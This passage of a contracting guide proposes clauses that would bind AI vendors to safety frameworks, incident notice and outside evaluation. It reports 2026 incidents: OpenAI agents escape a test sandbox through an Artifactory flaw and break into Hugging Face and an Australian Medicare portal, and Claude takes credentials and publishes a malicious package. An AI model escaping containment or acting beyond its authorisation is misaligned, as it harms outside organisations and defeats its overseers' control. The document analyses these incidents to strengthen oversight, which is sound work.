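Smaller revisions are harder to classify. Version 2.2 narrowed a security standard by excluding all sophisticated insiders from the threats the standard had to withstand. The previous version excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a hostile state. Anthropic called the revision minor, but under the sample clause it would have weakened the commitment if the schedule listed that standard. In May 2026, version 3.3 revised the threshold for models that could help produce novel chemical or biological weapons, in order to "better track the threat model of concern". A customer would have to compare the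 two texts to learn whether the new threshold applies to more models or fewer. Anthropic makes this easier by publishing marked-up comparisons for several versions, including this one.

### Vague commitments and vendor discretion

A contract can bind a vendor only to what the framework commits it to do, and much of a typical framework describes aims and judgments. In version 3.0 of its framework, Anthropic recommends that a developer make a "strong argument" that its models will not greatly increase the chance of a catastrophe. Competent experts could disagree about whether an argument is strong, so an arbitrator would have little basis for a ruling and might defer to the vendor.

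The same document also contains commitments with deadlines, which are the best candidates for the schedule because anyone with the right records can check whether they were met. Anthropic must publish a Risk Report every three to six months. Within 30 days of deciding that an internally deployed model falls within the scope of those reports, it must publish a discussion of how that model affects its risk analysis. About once a year, it must commission an outside review of whether it followed the policy's main procedures. However, that review covers "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", and a vendor could meet every deadline and still release a dangerous model.

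The vendor's discretion weakens the commitments that look most concrete. A duty to apply safeguards above a threshold has no effect until the vendor concludes that a model has crossed it. In February 2026 Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research. It acknowledged that ruling this out was becoming harder and that its assessments were more subjective than it would like. It also published a report on the risk that the model would sabotage its work, as it had promised to do for models clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5. Outsiders could examine the report, but Anthropic still decided whether the threshold applied. Its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, makes the judgment calls on what it means.

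A buyer is unlikely to obtain the power to overrule such decisions, but it can ask the vendor to make them reasonably and in good faith, and to keep a written record of the evidence. Californian law already implies a duty of good faith when a contract gives one party discretion. Irish law, which governs Anthropic's and OpenAI's contracts with European customers, does not recognise an equally general duty, so European buyers have more reason to write one into the contract. The written record could let a buyer show that the vendor had ignored its own test results, which is easier than proving that another expert would have reached a different conclusion.

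### How a buyer would learn of a breach

Most breaches would happen inside the vendor, where no customer can see them. Customers can easily find public changes to a framework, but they would have a much harder time discovering that the vendor had skipped a test or released a model before its safeguards were ready.

In October 2024 Anthropic reported that it had finished one round of evaluations three days late, omitted some basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities, and not designed tests in one area to establish the safety margin that its policy described. It judged that none of these lapses had created more than minimal risk. Under the sample clause, most would probably not have been material departures. The report is still useful to a drafter because it shows that breaches in practice are small and technical, and that a customer would not have known about them unless the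 vendor had disclosed them.

Paragraph 5 of the sample clause therefore requires a yearly certificate. A false certificate would expose the vendor to a claim for misrepresentation as well as breach, so the officer who signs it has a reason to check with the safety team first. Anthropic's policy requires it to tell its board promptly when it confirms a report of non-compliance that involves a material safety risk, but leaves public notice optional. A clause could also require it to tell the customer when it tells the board. The customer could ask to see the annual outside review in confidence, since the policy requires Anthropic to commission the review but does not expressly require it to publish the result. A right for the customer to send in its own evaluators would go further but would be much harder to obtain.

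### Frozen text and the one-way promise

Vendors can object, with good reason, that safety testing is young and that a contract fixing today's methods could force a vendor to keep using them after it had found better ones. In 2024, for example, Anthropic stopped relying on tests chosen in advance, partly because they might miss new risks. It also lengthened the time between full evaluations from three months to six, after finding that the shorter schedule rushed the work and reduced its quality. By 2026 it considered fixed lists of controls for future models too rigid.

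A one-way promise answers much of this objection, because the clause applies only when the vendor weakens its framework. The vendor can still add tests, lower a threshold so that safeguards apply earlier, or publish more, all without notifying anyone. The indemnity in clause 13.1 already works this way, and it doesn't stop OpenAI from offering better indemnities.

The reply is weaker where a vendor substitutes one measure for another. Less frequent evaluations are a reduction if the parties count evaluations, but may be an improvement if the tests become more thorough. Paragraph 3 requires the vendor, which has the evidence, to show that the substitute does not increase the risk. If the vendor fails to persuade the customer or an arbitrator, it loses one contract but can still use the new method. An error therefore does much less harm than it would under a clause that required consent, which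 is a good reason to combine the one-way promise with a right to leave.

A customer that had found a cheaper model could abuse the right to leave by using a trivial edit to escape two years of minimum payments. A vendor could fairly ask to limit the schedule to a few important commitments, or to add the word "materially" to paragraph 2. The buyer loses little by agreeing to the first request, but the second would reopen arguments about whether a change such as the one in version 2.2 was minor.

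If customers could enforce every sentence of a framework, vendors' lawyers would also have more reason to remove precise sentences from the next edition. Anthropic concluded from its 2024 lapses that its policy needed more flexibility, even though no customer had threatened to sue. The floor protects a buyer against this during its contract, but the next buyer would start from the vaguer text. This effect is hard to measure, but it is a reason to bind vendors to a short list of commitments they have already shown they can keep.

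### What the law now enforces

Public authorities can already enforce some published frameworks. GovAI notes that such frameworks served as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act, so rules that began as voluntary are now partly law.

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It applies most heavily to developers that have used more than 10^26 computing operations to train a model and have annual revenue above $500 million. Such a developer must write, publish and comply with a framework for managing catastrophic risk. If it materially changes the framework, it must publish the new text and its reasons within 30 days. Only the state's attorney general can sue over violations, and the civil penalty is up to $1 million for each.

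New York's act follows a similar model. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the legal news service Mondaq in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026), so a contract signed in late 2026 will probably still be in force then. In Europe, the AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. One way to show compliance is to follow a voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed in 2025 and which commits signatories to adopt and implement a safety framework. The European Commission can fine these providers from 2 August 2026. All of these regimes also require AI developers to report serious incidents.

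These laws may not cover the document a buyer has read. Anthropic says in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy that it addresses requirements such as SB 53's in "separate compliance frameworks". If Anthropic broke a promise that appeared only in the policy, California's attorney general might have no claim under SB 53's duty to follow a published framework. A buyer that wants both documents to bind the vendor has to name both in the contract.

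A vendor can hardly refuse to promise a customer that it will follow its safety framework when the statutes already require it to. Anthropic may have made this promise already in clause D.1, which requires it to obey the law. If that clause covers SB 53, a serious failure to follow the framework the statute requires would also be a breach of contract. Anthropic could reply that SB 53 regulates how it develops models and manages risk, whereas D.1 concerns only the supply of services to the customer. An express promise to follow the framework would settle the point. OpenAI's customers have no equivalent of D.1, so they would need to negotiate an express promise.

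Even where a statute covers the vendor's safety framework, a contract clause would give the buyer rights that the law does not. The buyer could act without waiting for a public authority to investigate. It would learn that the framework was being weakened before the change took effect, whereas California lets the developer publish a changed framework up to 30 days afterwards. It could leave without paying for the rest of the term, and it would keep its rights if legislators repealed or narrowed the statute during the contract. The public authority still has powers that a customer lacks, such as seeking penalties without having to prove loss.

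## Telling customers about safety incidents

A yearly certificate could reach a customer almost a year after the event it describes. Vendors already promise much faster notice of breaches of the personal data they handle for the customer.

### The data-breach notice

European data protection law requires a company that processes personal data for a customer to report breaches to that customer without undue delay. The customer needs to know quickly because it generally has only 72 hours to tell its own regulator. Vendors put this duty in the data processing addendum. Under clause 2.7 of OpenAI's addendum, the duty starts when OpenAI becomes aware of a breach, but the clause sets no deadline in hours. Anthropic's *Data Processing Addendum* (2025) sets an outer limit of 48 hours. It also lists what Anthropic will report where reasonably possible, including roughly how many people and records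 the breach affects.

Anthropic's duty to report a breach, like OpenAI's, covers only the customer's personal data. Suppose a manufacturer puts designs for an unreleased engine into a prompt and a hacker steals them from the vendor. If the designs contain no personal data, neither company's addendum requires the vendor to report the theft. OpenAI's confidentiality clause requires the company to protect such information but not to report a leak.

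The two addenda also do not cover an agent's attack on an outside network, even if the network belongs to another customer, because the vendor does not process the data stored there on that customer's behalf.

Some buyers' lawyers ask for more. *AI Clauses in Commercial Contracts* (2026), a guide from the contract-review software company ThoughtRiver, offers a clause requiring notice within 24 hours of three events: a breach of an AI system that processes the customer's data, a materially inaccurate output that someone may rely on, and a regulatory investigation of the supplier's AI. Even this clause would miss a lot, as three incidents from the summer of 2026 show.

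### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of how well models can find and exploit security flaws, in an environment meant to be sealed off from the internet. The agents escaped through a flaw in Artifactory, a program that supplied them with software packages. They then ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines and downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August.

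Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. The next day OpenAI, a Hugging Face customer, asked whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. It was in the same position as any buyer that reads about a supplier's incident in a blog post. On 20 July OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were involved and told Hugging Face. It told the public on 21 July.

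Under a 72-hour clause, OpenAI's deadline would have depended on which event started the 72 hours. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) emphasised that OpenAI had missed several earlier warnings. The table applies the 72-hour limit to the dates in OpenAI's report.

| Event that starts the clock | Date | Notice due |
|---|---|---|
| An internal team sees an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission | About 26 May | About 29 May |
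| Responders trace a scan of the research network to agents in ExploitGym | 27 June | 30 June |
| Responders find that someone has taken administrator control of Artifactory, and take it offline | 5 July | 8 July |
| OpenAI finds evidence linking its agents to the Hugging Face attack | 20 July | 23 July |
| OpenAI publishes its technical report | 26 August | 29 August |

A clause triggered by an attack on an outsider would have required notice by 23 July, and OpenAI's public statement would have met that deadline if the contract accepted a web post as notice. A clause triggered by a completed investigation could have let OpenAI wait until late August. A clause triggered by a loss of control inside the vendor's own systems would have required notice by 8 July, three days before the attack.

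The data-breach notice requirement did not apply, because OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data. The first two parts of ThoughtRiver's clause did not apply either, since the test environment did not process customer data and nobody was relying on a wrong answer. A clause limited to "the Services" might not have covered the incident, because the model that did most of the damage was an internal prototype that OpenAI never meant to sell. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI does sell, also took part, but without the safeguards that customers' versions have.

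### The Medicare portal

On 18 June (early on 19 June in Australia), an OpenAI agent with a research task about medical spending broke into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for the country's Medicare health insurance. WBOI's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke* (2026) gives the date as 18 July, but documents tabled in the Australian parliament support the June date. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on those documents, reports that OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident internally by 12 August, after a review of past agent runs. It emailed Services Australia on 10 September.

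A clause requiring notice within 72 hours of the vendor becoming aware of an incident would have required OpenAI to give notice by 15 August at the latest. OpenAI missed that date by 26 days, which it attributed to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. If the 72 hours had started only on confirmation, OpenAI could have argued that it met the deadline, because it decided for itself when it had finished confirming. At a parliamentary hearing on 6 October, its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, abandoned the approach of waiting for confirmation. He said it was "better to inform even with partial information", as quoted in Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

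Whether this incident met a contractual definition is less clear than in the Hugging Face case. The agent read internal files and wrote a small test file to the server, but OpenAI found no access to personal information or credentials. Australia's deputy prime minister called the information "not particularly sensitive". A clause that covered only serious harm might have missed the first known case of an AI agent breaking into the Australian government's systems. To cover cases like this, a clause has to count unauthorised access as an incident whatever the agent finds. ThoughtRiver's clause would have applied only when an official investigation began, after the prime minister had announced the breach.

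OpenAI also sent the email to an address meant for tip-offs from the public, and nobody at the agency looked at it for almost 36 hours. The email took nine days to reach the prime minister's office. A contract can prevent such delays by naming a security contact and requiring a phone call.

### Anthropic's three incidents

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs for similar behaviour. It began on Thursday 23 July and the same day found transcripts in which Claude might have reached the internet. By 24 July it had identified three incidents, the earliest dating from April. It tried to tell the organisations involved on Monday 27 July but could reach only two of them. It published an account on 30 July.

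A 72-hour deadline would have fallen on 27 July if counted from identification, or on Sunday 26 July if counted from the first suspicious transcripts. Anthropic's notice to the affected organisations would have met the 27 July deadline, but the public post would have been three days late for other customers.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes one incident in which Claude took credentials and reached a database holding several hundred rows of a company's production data, and another in which it published a malicious software package that ran on 15 outside systems. No customer data was involved, so the addendum's 48-hour duty did not apply. Anthropic considered the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", because its prompt had wrongly told Claude that it had no internet access.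 If a clause covered only misalignment, meaning behaviour that a model's developer did not intend, Anthropic could have argued that the clause did not apply. The definition of an incident should therefore depend on what the model did and leave the cause for the investigation.

It should also cover tests run by others. These incidents happened in an environment belonging to Irregular, an outside testing company. On 4 August, the UK's AI Security Institute reported a separate case in which Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during the institute's tests.

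### What public authorities receive

Customers learned about these incidents from public posts and the press. Developers have to report some incidents to governments, but under different definitions and deadlines.

| Rule | What the developer must report | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Death or injury from stolen model weights or loss of control; harm from a catastrophic risk; a model deceiving its developer in a way that greatly raises such a risk | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | California's Office of Emergency Services, or an appropriate authority in an emergency |
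| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Critical safety incidents, defined much as in California | 72 hours | The state |
| The EU's code of practice | Serious incidents, including cyberattacks | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach | The Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |

California's definition would probably not have covered any of the three incidents. Nobody died or was injured. OpenAI's agents did defeat its controls, but the statute's deception provision excludes evaluations designed to elicit the behaviour, and OpenAI could have argued that a hacking test was such an evaluation. The EU code fits better because it expressly mentions cyberattacks. If it applied to the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI would have had until 25 July to report it. Whether the code applied might depend on GPT-5.6 Sol's part in the attack,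 since the prototype was never on the European market.

None of these rules requires the developer to send its report to customers. California exempts the reports from its public-records law and will publish only anonymised summaries. Under the EU code, developers should help their business users report incidents to them, so information moves mainly from customer to vendor. Financial-sector law does require some banks and insurers to include notice duties in their technology contracts.

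Australia's government is considering mandatory reporting of AI-related cybersecurity incidents, which OpenAI told a parliamentary inquiry it would welcome. OpenAI has also announced its own framework for disclosing misalignment. The same month, it discussed one case, the "wiki incident", only after Reuters reported it, according to Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*. OpenAI said at the time that the industry had no clear standard for such reports. A buyer could attach the new framework to the order form but would still need to add a reporting deadline.

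### A sample notice clause

The following text could go in an OpenAI order form or a signed amendment to Anthropic's terms.

> (1) "Safety Incident" means an event in which a model developed by Vendor or its affiliates, whether or not it has been released, does any of the following, including in tests run by others: (a) gains unauthorised access to an outsider's computer system; (b) gains unauthorised administrator control of a system belonging to Vendor or its testing partners; or (c) causes or nearly causes death, serious injury or large-scale damage, including through a failure of its safeguards. This applies whatever the cause of the event and whether or not it affects Customer's data. (2) Vendor will notify Customer in writing within 72 hours after anyone working for Vendor on safety, security or incident response has reasonable grounds to believe that a Safety Incident has occurred.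 If the incident may affect Customer's systems or data, Vendor will instead notify the security contact named in this Order Form by telephone and email within 24 hours. (3) The notice will state what Vendor knows about the event, its dates, the models involved, whether the models Customer uses could behave in the same way, and what Customer should do. Vendor may omit details that would help an attacker or identify an affected organisation. (4) Vendor will update Customer every 14 days until it finishes investigating, and will then provide a written account of the causes and any earlier warnings. Each quarter, Vendor will send Customer a list of other events in which a model escaped a control meant to isolate it. (5) Vendor will tell Customer when it reports a Safety Incident to a public authority, unless the law forbids this. (6) A notice is not an admission of fault. Customer may share it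 in confidence with its insurers, regulators, advisers and business customers. (7) Customer may suspend its use of an affected model until Vendor has answered its reasonable written questions, for up to 60 days. Any minimum commitment will fall in proportion to the suspension.

In the 2026 cases, paragraph 2 would have required notice by 8 July for OpenAI's loss of control over Artifactory, 23 July for the Hugging Face attack, and 15 August for the Medicare portal. Anthropic would have had until 26 or 27 July, depending on whether the first transcripts gave reasonable grounds.

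The phrase "reasonable grounds to believe" has some precedent. The EU code, which the main vendors have signed, covers cases where a developer suspects with reasonable likelihood that its model caused the harm. Under the bill New York's legislature passed in 2025, before later amendments, the reporting period began when a developer learned facts supporting a reasonable belief that an incident had occurred.

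A contract also has to specify whose knowledge starts the deadline for notifying customers. OpenAI wrote that in early July the significance of the agents' communications was "not apparent to leaders responsible for incident detection and response", although another internal team had seen agents using the message board in May. If only an executive's knowledge counted, the deadline would not start until lower-level staff passed the information up. Paragraph 2 counts the knowledge of anyone working on safety, security or incident response, but not that of a researcher in another department who noticed something odd and told nobody.

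Awareness is still a flawed trigger because a vendor that does not look for incidents will not become aware of them. Anthropic's earliest incident went unnoticed from April to July. A contract could start the clock when the vendor should have known about an incident, but the buyer would need the vendor's logs to prove when that was. Adding monitoring to the commitments in the safety-framework schedule would be easier. OpenAI says its current monitoring of models' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. It aims to extend that monitoring to every workload where a model has access to tools.

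Paragraph 4 requires an account of earlier warnings because a narrower investigation could miss them. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked two independent research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to analyse only the events of 7 to 13 July in the Hugging Face incident. The alerts of 27 June and 5 July fell outside that period, but OpenAI covered them in its own report.

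The permission in paragraph 6 to share notices matters most to software companies that build on a vendor's models. Clause 7.3 of the OpenAI agreement allows a customer to pass confidential information to its affiliates, employees, contractors and agents, but not to its own customers. A software company that forwarded a notice to a hospital using its product could break the contract, unless OpenAI had already published the facts.

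Under paragraph 7 the customer can pause without paying for capacity it does not use. Some incidents might also justify a right to leave.

### Vendors' objections

Vendors can reasonably object that an early notice could help attackers, because any of the thousands of customers who received it might leak details of an unrepaired flaw. But a useful notice can leave out those details. OpenAI (2026) said in its first public statement that its models had exploited an unknown flaw in a program that stores software packages, but it did not name the program, Artifactory, until a week later. Anthropic likewise withheld most of its transcripts to protect the organisations involved. A vendor might also ask to delay a notice when the police request it in writing, and a buyer could agree if the delay had a fixed limit.

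The legal risk is harder to remove. Anthropic's addendum already provides that a breach notice is not an acknowledgement of fault, and paragraph 6 extends that rule to safety incidents. But a prosecutor or an injured company could still use the facts in the notice, and the Australian inquiry is considering criminal charges over the Medicare breach. To limit this risk, paragraph 3 requires facts but not legal conclusions, and a vendor could fairly insist on keeping its lawyers' reports private. Staying silent also carries legal and political risks. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained about both the breach and OpenAI taking "way too long" to report it.

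Vendors may also worry about sending notices that turn out to be wrong. ThoughtRiver reports that suppliers resist very short deadlines, especially for inaccurate outputs, which can take time to confirm. As a compromise, it suggests 24 hours for security breaches and 48 to 72 hours for accuracy problems. The sample clause mostly avoids this problem because it does not cover ordinary wrong answers. Vendors can also manage corrections to earlier notices. OpenAI's first statement described one of the models as "pre-release", and a week later the company explained that the model was a research prototype never intended for release. Nothing suggests that the correction did OpenAI much harm.

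Frequent notices could become a serious problem, because an employee who receives a warning every few days will soon stop reading them. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about incidents involving its agents. The definition keeps the number of notices down by requiring access to an outsider's system, administrator control of an internal one, or actual or narrowly avoided serious harm. Anthropic's review of 141,006 runs found three incidents that would have qualified. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a later review of internal evaluations, which found models making use of badly configured test environments but found no compromise of outside systems. Those cases would mostly belong in the quarterly list. A vendor with many incidents in one month could also group them in a single notice if it met the deadline for each.

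Finally, a vendor may say that its customers can do nothing with the information, because the models they use have safeguards that the test models lacked. Anthropic believes the safeguards on its released models would have blocked the behaviour it found, and OpenAI believes its production safeguards would have detected the attack on Hugging Face. This may be right for many buyers, whose daily use of the product might not change after a notice about an internal test. Such a notice would matter more to a company that gives agents access to its own systems, or to one that an agent has attacked. Kwon agreed at the hearing that Services Australia might never have discovered its breach without OpenAI's email.

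## Rights to outside evaluation and audit

A buyer receives an incident notice only if the vendor finds a problem and reports it. Outside testing would give the buyer a second source of information, but the standard terms provide only a narrow version of it. Under clause 5.2 of its Services Agreement, OpenAI will send a customer its most recent security audit reports on written request, no more than once a year, and the customer must treat them as OpenAI's confidential information.

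Clause 5.2 states that OpenAI "has completed audits" by an independent auditor but does not commit the company to commissioning another, so OpenAI could meet the duty for years by sending the same report. Clause 12.3 adds that beta services, including anything OpenAI labels a preview or early access, have not gone through the same auditing, so a customer trying a new model in preview may be using one the auditor never examined.

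The April 2026 version for US government buyers repeats clause 5.2 word for word, so the clause is probably still in the commercial agreement. Government buyers can also get an addendum in which OpenAI promises "commercially reasonable efforts" to keep its accreditation under FedRAMP, the US government's security approval programme for cloud services. A commercial buyer could ask for the same promise about the yearly audit.

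Anthropic's Commercial Terms have no equivalent of clause 5.2. Anthropic offers audit reports through an online Trust & Compliance Center, but a buyer that depends on them should include a right to them in its signed amendment.

### What a SOC 2 report examines

Customers of both vendors normally receive SOC 2 reports, which an independent accounting firm writes under standards set by the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. The auditor examines the controls that protect a system, such as who can log in, how staff approve software changes and how the vendor detects intruders. Every SOC 2 report covers security, and the vendor can add other subjects, including availability and privacy. A Type I report assesses whether the controls were well designed on one date, and a Type II report also tests whether they worked over a period, usually several months. For example, the auditor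 might check whether the vendor closed the accounts of a sample of former employees. The vendor writes the description of the system, so it largely decides what the auditor examines.

SOC 2 reports are useful to a customer worried about leaks of its prompts, but they go out of date quickly. Salesforce's download page, *SOC 2 Report* (2025), offers a report on OpenAI that covers January to June 2025. Salesforce last updated the entry on 7 November, more than four months after that period ended.

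A SOC 2 auditor can complete the audit without querying the model. The report will not show whether the model could help someone build a weapon, whether a determined user could get past its safeguards, or whether an agent stays within its instructions. It may also leave out the part of the company where the danger arises. Clause 5.2 concerns controls "for the Services", but OpenAI's agents began their attack on Hugging Face from a research environment, so an auditor could have given the commercial service a clean report that same week.

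A third-party evaluation examines the model and its safeguards. One common type measures what a model can do in a dangerous field, often with the safeguards reduced, because they might fail. Another measures how hard it is to make the released product do something it should refuse. Both usually need access that ordinary customers lack. In an account of its voluntary commitments, Anthropic lists regular evaluations for warning signs of catastrophic risk, and internal and external red teaming, in which testers try to make a system fail. But it says only that it "may employ" these techniques, so the list would give a buyer little protection unless the contract replaced "may" with "must".

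### How a customer's own tests can break the contract

A buyer that cannot get an evaluation from the vendor might try to run its own. OpenAI clearly allows some testing, since clause 4.3 makes its customers responsible for judging whether output is accurate and suitable. For example, a bank can ask its new chatbot a thousand sample questions and count the wrong answers.

The bank runs into difficulty if it wants to test whether a hostile user could make the chatbot ignore its limits. Clause 3.3(h) forbids customers to bypass "protective measures or safety mitigations for the Services", and a successful test does that. Requests for prohibited content could also break the usage policies, even if the model refuses them. The bank has a good argument that it may test filters it built itself, because they belong to its own application and not to OpenAI's services. But a single test message may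 pass through both the bank's filters and OpenAI's safeguards.

The ban on reverse engineering in clause 3.3(d) is less of an obstacle. The clause defines reverse engineering to cover attempts to copy the model or discover the "underlying components" of the service. Recording how a model behaves does not fit that definition well, though trying to work out how a safeguard operates comes closer. Anthropic's clause D.4 bans reverse engineering without defining it. It also bans supporting anyone else's attempt, so hiring a testing firm does not avoid the ban.

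Anthropic's *Usage Policy* addresses safeguard testing more openly. It prohibits customers from intentionally bypassing guardrails "without prior authorization from Anthropic", which implies that Anthropic will sometimes agree, but it gives no procedure or deadline for requests. Customers in cybersecurity and the life sciences can apply for adjusted safeguards through Anthropic's verification programmes, but these are for people whose legitimate work the safeguards obstruct. The policy also permits authorised security testing of computer systems, which lets a customer use Claude to test its own network but not to test Claude itself. The same rules apply to customers that buy Claude through a cloud firm.

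OpenAI's express ban on bypassing safety mitigations is fairly recent. *New OpenAI Services Agreement* (2025), a post on OpenAI's developer forum, gives 31 May 2025 as the date the current type of agreement replaced the Business Terms. An earlier edition of the Business Terms prohibited reverse engineering but did not mention safety mitigations, so any ban on bypassing them would have had to come from an incorporated policy. That edition also had no clause on audit reports. By the May 2025 agreement, customers had gained a right to read audit reports, but OpenAI had restricted their ability to do their own audits.

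A customer that breaks clause 3.3 risks a claim for indirect losses, such as lost profits, as well as suspension. Clause 14.1 normally bars either side from claiming these losses but makes an exception for this breach. The twelve-month cap would still apply unless OpenAI could show gross negligence or wilful misconduct, and wilful misconduct is easier to allege when the test was deliberate. OpenAI could also keep the test transcripts after the contract ended.

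When a bank tests its own OpenAI-based chatbot, OpenAI's monitoring could mistake the test for an attack, and OpenAI could suspend the account that serves the bank's customers. This is a more realistic risk than a lawsuit, which is unlikely. Anthropic's policy allows it to throttle or suspend an account on suspicion alone.

### A carve-out for safety testing

A carve-out is an exception written into a prohibition. For safety testing it needs to identify the testers and the accounts they will use, set limits that protect other people, and switch off the contract's penalties. The following text could go in an order form or an amendment:

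> (1) Customer, and any testing firm Vendor approves, may test how the Services respond to error and misuse in Customer's own applications, including whether safeguards work. Vendor will answer a request for approval within 10 business days and will not refuse unreasonably. (2) Testers will use only accounts that Customer has identified to Vendor. They will not disrupt the service for others, use other people's data without permission, or seek model weights, source code or assistance with biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons. (3) Customer will promptly report any serious weakness to Vendor and keep it confidential until Vendor has fixed it or for 90 days, whichever is shorter. (4) Testing under this clause does not breach any restriction or policy of Vendor. It gives Vendor no right to suspend Customer's other accounts, claim an indemnity or end the contract. (5) Vendor may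 stop a test that puts others at immediate risk.

Identified accounts help the vendor's monitoring staff recognise the tests, and they prevent a suspension from affecting the live product. An ordinary buyer loses nothing from the exclusion for weapons, and a vendor would probably refuse to sign without it. Without the 90-day limit, the vendor could keep a finding secret indefinitely by never fixing the weakness.

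The buyer should also settle who controls the evaluation results. Under the standard agreement, the customer owns the output, and its transcripts are its confidential information. But the results of data inspections become OpenAI's confidential information, and OpenAI might ask for the same treatment of evaluation results.

A company that buys a model through a cloud provider also needs the provider's permission, because the provider has its own usage rules. Getting permission is harder for a company that buys a model as part of another firm's software, because the software firm cannot waive OpenAI's restrictions. The software firm would need an exception in its own order form with OpenAI that extends to its clients.

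### Four rights a buyer could ask for

A buyer learns little about the model's most dangerous capabilities by testing its own application. To assess them, it needs rights to evaluations by specialists, which vary widely in price.

| Right | Cost | Confidentiality problem | What the buyer learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receive existing evaluation reports | Staff time at the vendor | Vendor removes sensitive details; buyer may not pass the report on | What evaluators found, within a scope the vendor accepted |
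| Require access for named evaluators | Engineering time at the vendor, plus the evaluator's work | Evaluator's agreement with the vendor may stop it from telling the buyer anything | Whether a competent outsider examined the model, and its main conclusions |
| Appoint an evaluator | Probably the whole cost, paid by the buyer | Vendor must show secrets to someone it did not choose | Answers to the buyer's own questions |
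| Share one evaluation among customers | Split among the group | Every member must accept the same terms, and one leak harms all | Answers to questions the group has in common |

The simplest change is to widen the contract's definition of audit reports. OpenAI's agreement defines "Audit Reports" as "the third-party audit reports for the Services". This probably doesn't cover outside evaluations of a model, because clause 5.2 describes audits of security controls. Adding "and reports by independent evaluators on the capabilities or safeguards of any model Customer uses" would give the buyer a right to those reports without a new mechanism. The clause should cover every such report, so that the vendor can't send only the favorable ones. It should also let the buyer show the reports to its insurer and regulators, which clause 7.3 generally does not allow.

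**Access for named evaluators.** The buyer asks the vendor to give a body such as METR or the UK's AI Security Institute access to its models before release. Neither body is a party to the contract, so the vendor can promise only to offer access, and the clause should name substitutes in case an evaluator declines. The vendor can also narrow the scope of an evaluation, as OpenAI did for the outside review of the Hugging Face incident, so a useful clause would let the evaluator tell customers what it asked to see and did not get.

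European data protection law has already led OpenAI to give customers a limited right to appoint an outside inspector. Clause 2.8 of its data processing addendum allows audits or inspections "by, or on behalf of, Customer", at the customer's expense and no more than once a year. The inspection must be necessary to confirm that OpenAI is handling personal data as agreed, and OpenAI may offer a summary of its audit reports instead where the law permits. The clause shows that OpenAI can accept outside inspection, but only on a subject where the law gave it little choice.

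Buyers' lawyers do ask for broader audit rights. ThoughtRiver offers a clause that would let the customer audit the supplier's models, training data and decision processes on ten business days' notice. Under this clause, the supplier pays for the audit unless it finds non-compliance, in which case the supplier reimburses the customer, so the supplier seems to pay either way. Usually the customer pays unless the auditor finds a breach. ThoughtRiver expects the parties to settle on a yearly audit by an agreed third party, limited to matters such as data use and security. The audit would exclude the model's architecture and training data unless there is evidence of a breach. A buyer that accepted this compromise would learn nothing about dangerous capabilities from the audit.

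Vendors also have a security reason to resist outside evaluation. An evaluator may need a model without its usual safeguards, and Claude's unauthorised actions during the AI Security Institute's tests show that outside testing can go wrong. A vendor can fairly insist on approving an evaluator's precautions, and it could not safely give such access to evaluators chosen separately by thousands of customers.

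One evaluation could serve every customer, as a SOC 2 audit already does. A vendor can also protect the shared report. The terms on the Salesforce page, for example, make OpenAI an intended beneficiary that can enforce the confidentiality rules as if it had signed them, although OpenAI's own agreement denies that status to everyone else.

A group of hospital companies could commission one evaluation of how a model handles medical requests and share the cost. They would need to agree on the questions in advance and discuss only safety, since competitors that share prices or contract terms may break competition law. Each company also needs the right to outside evaluation in its own order form. OpenAI's clause 15.6 requires customers to bring disputes individually, so the companies could not enforce the right as a group.

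Most buyers should ask vendors to share existing reports and give named evaluators access. These terms burden the vendor least and do not require the buyer to manage a technical project.

### Relying on pledges and audit laws

Vendors made several public promises about outside evaluation in September 2026. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposed embedded third-party evaluators, people from outside bodies who work within the developer. They could follow a model's development rather than briefly test the finished product. Amodei committed Anthropic to do this unilaterally. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match the commitment, according to the news agency ANI.

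On 29 September Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord with President Trump. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it.

Neither promise gives a customer any rights, because neither is part of the customer's contract. If a vendor removed its embedded evaluators, its customers might never find out. The accord's audit may also not be what a safety-minded buyer expects, because an audit of internal controls can establish that a company followed its procedures without testing whether its models are safe. The yearly outside review in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has the same limit.

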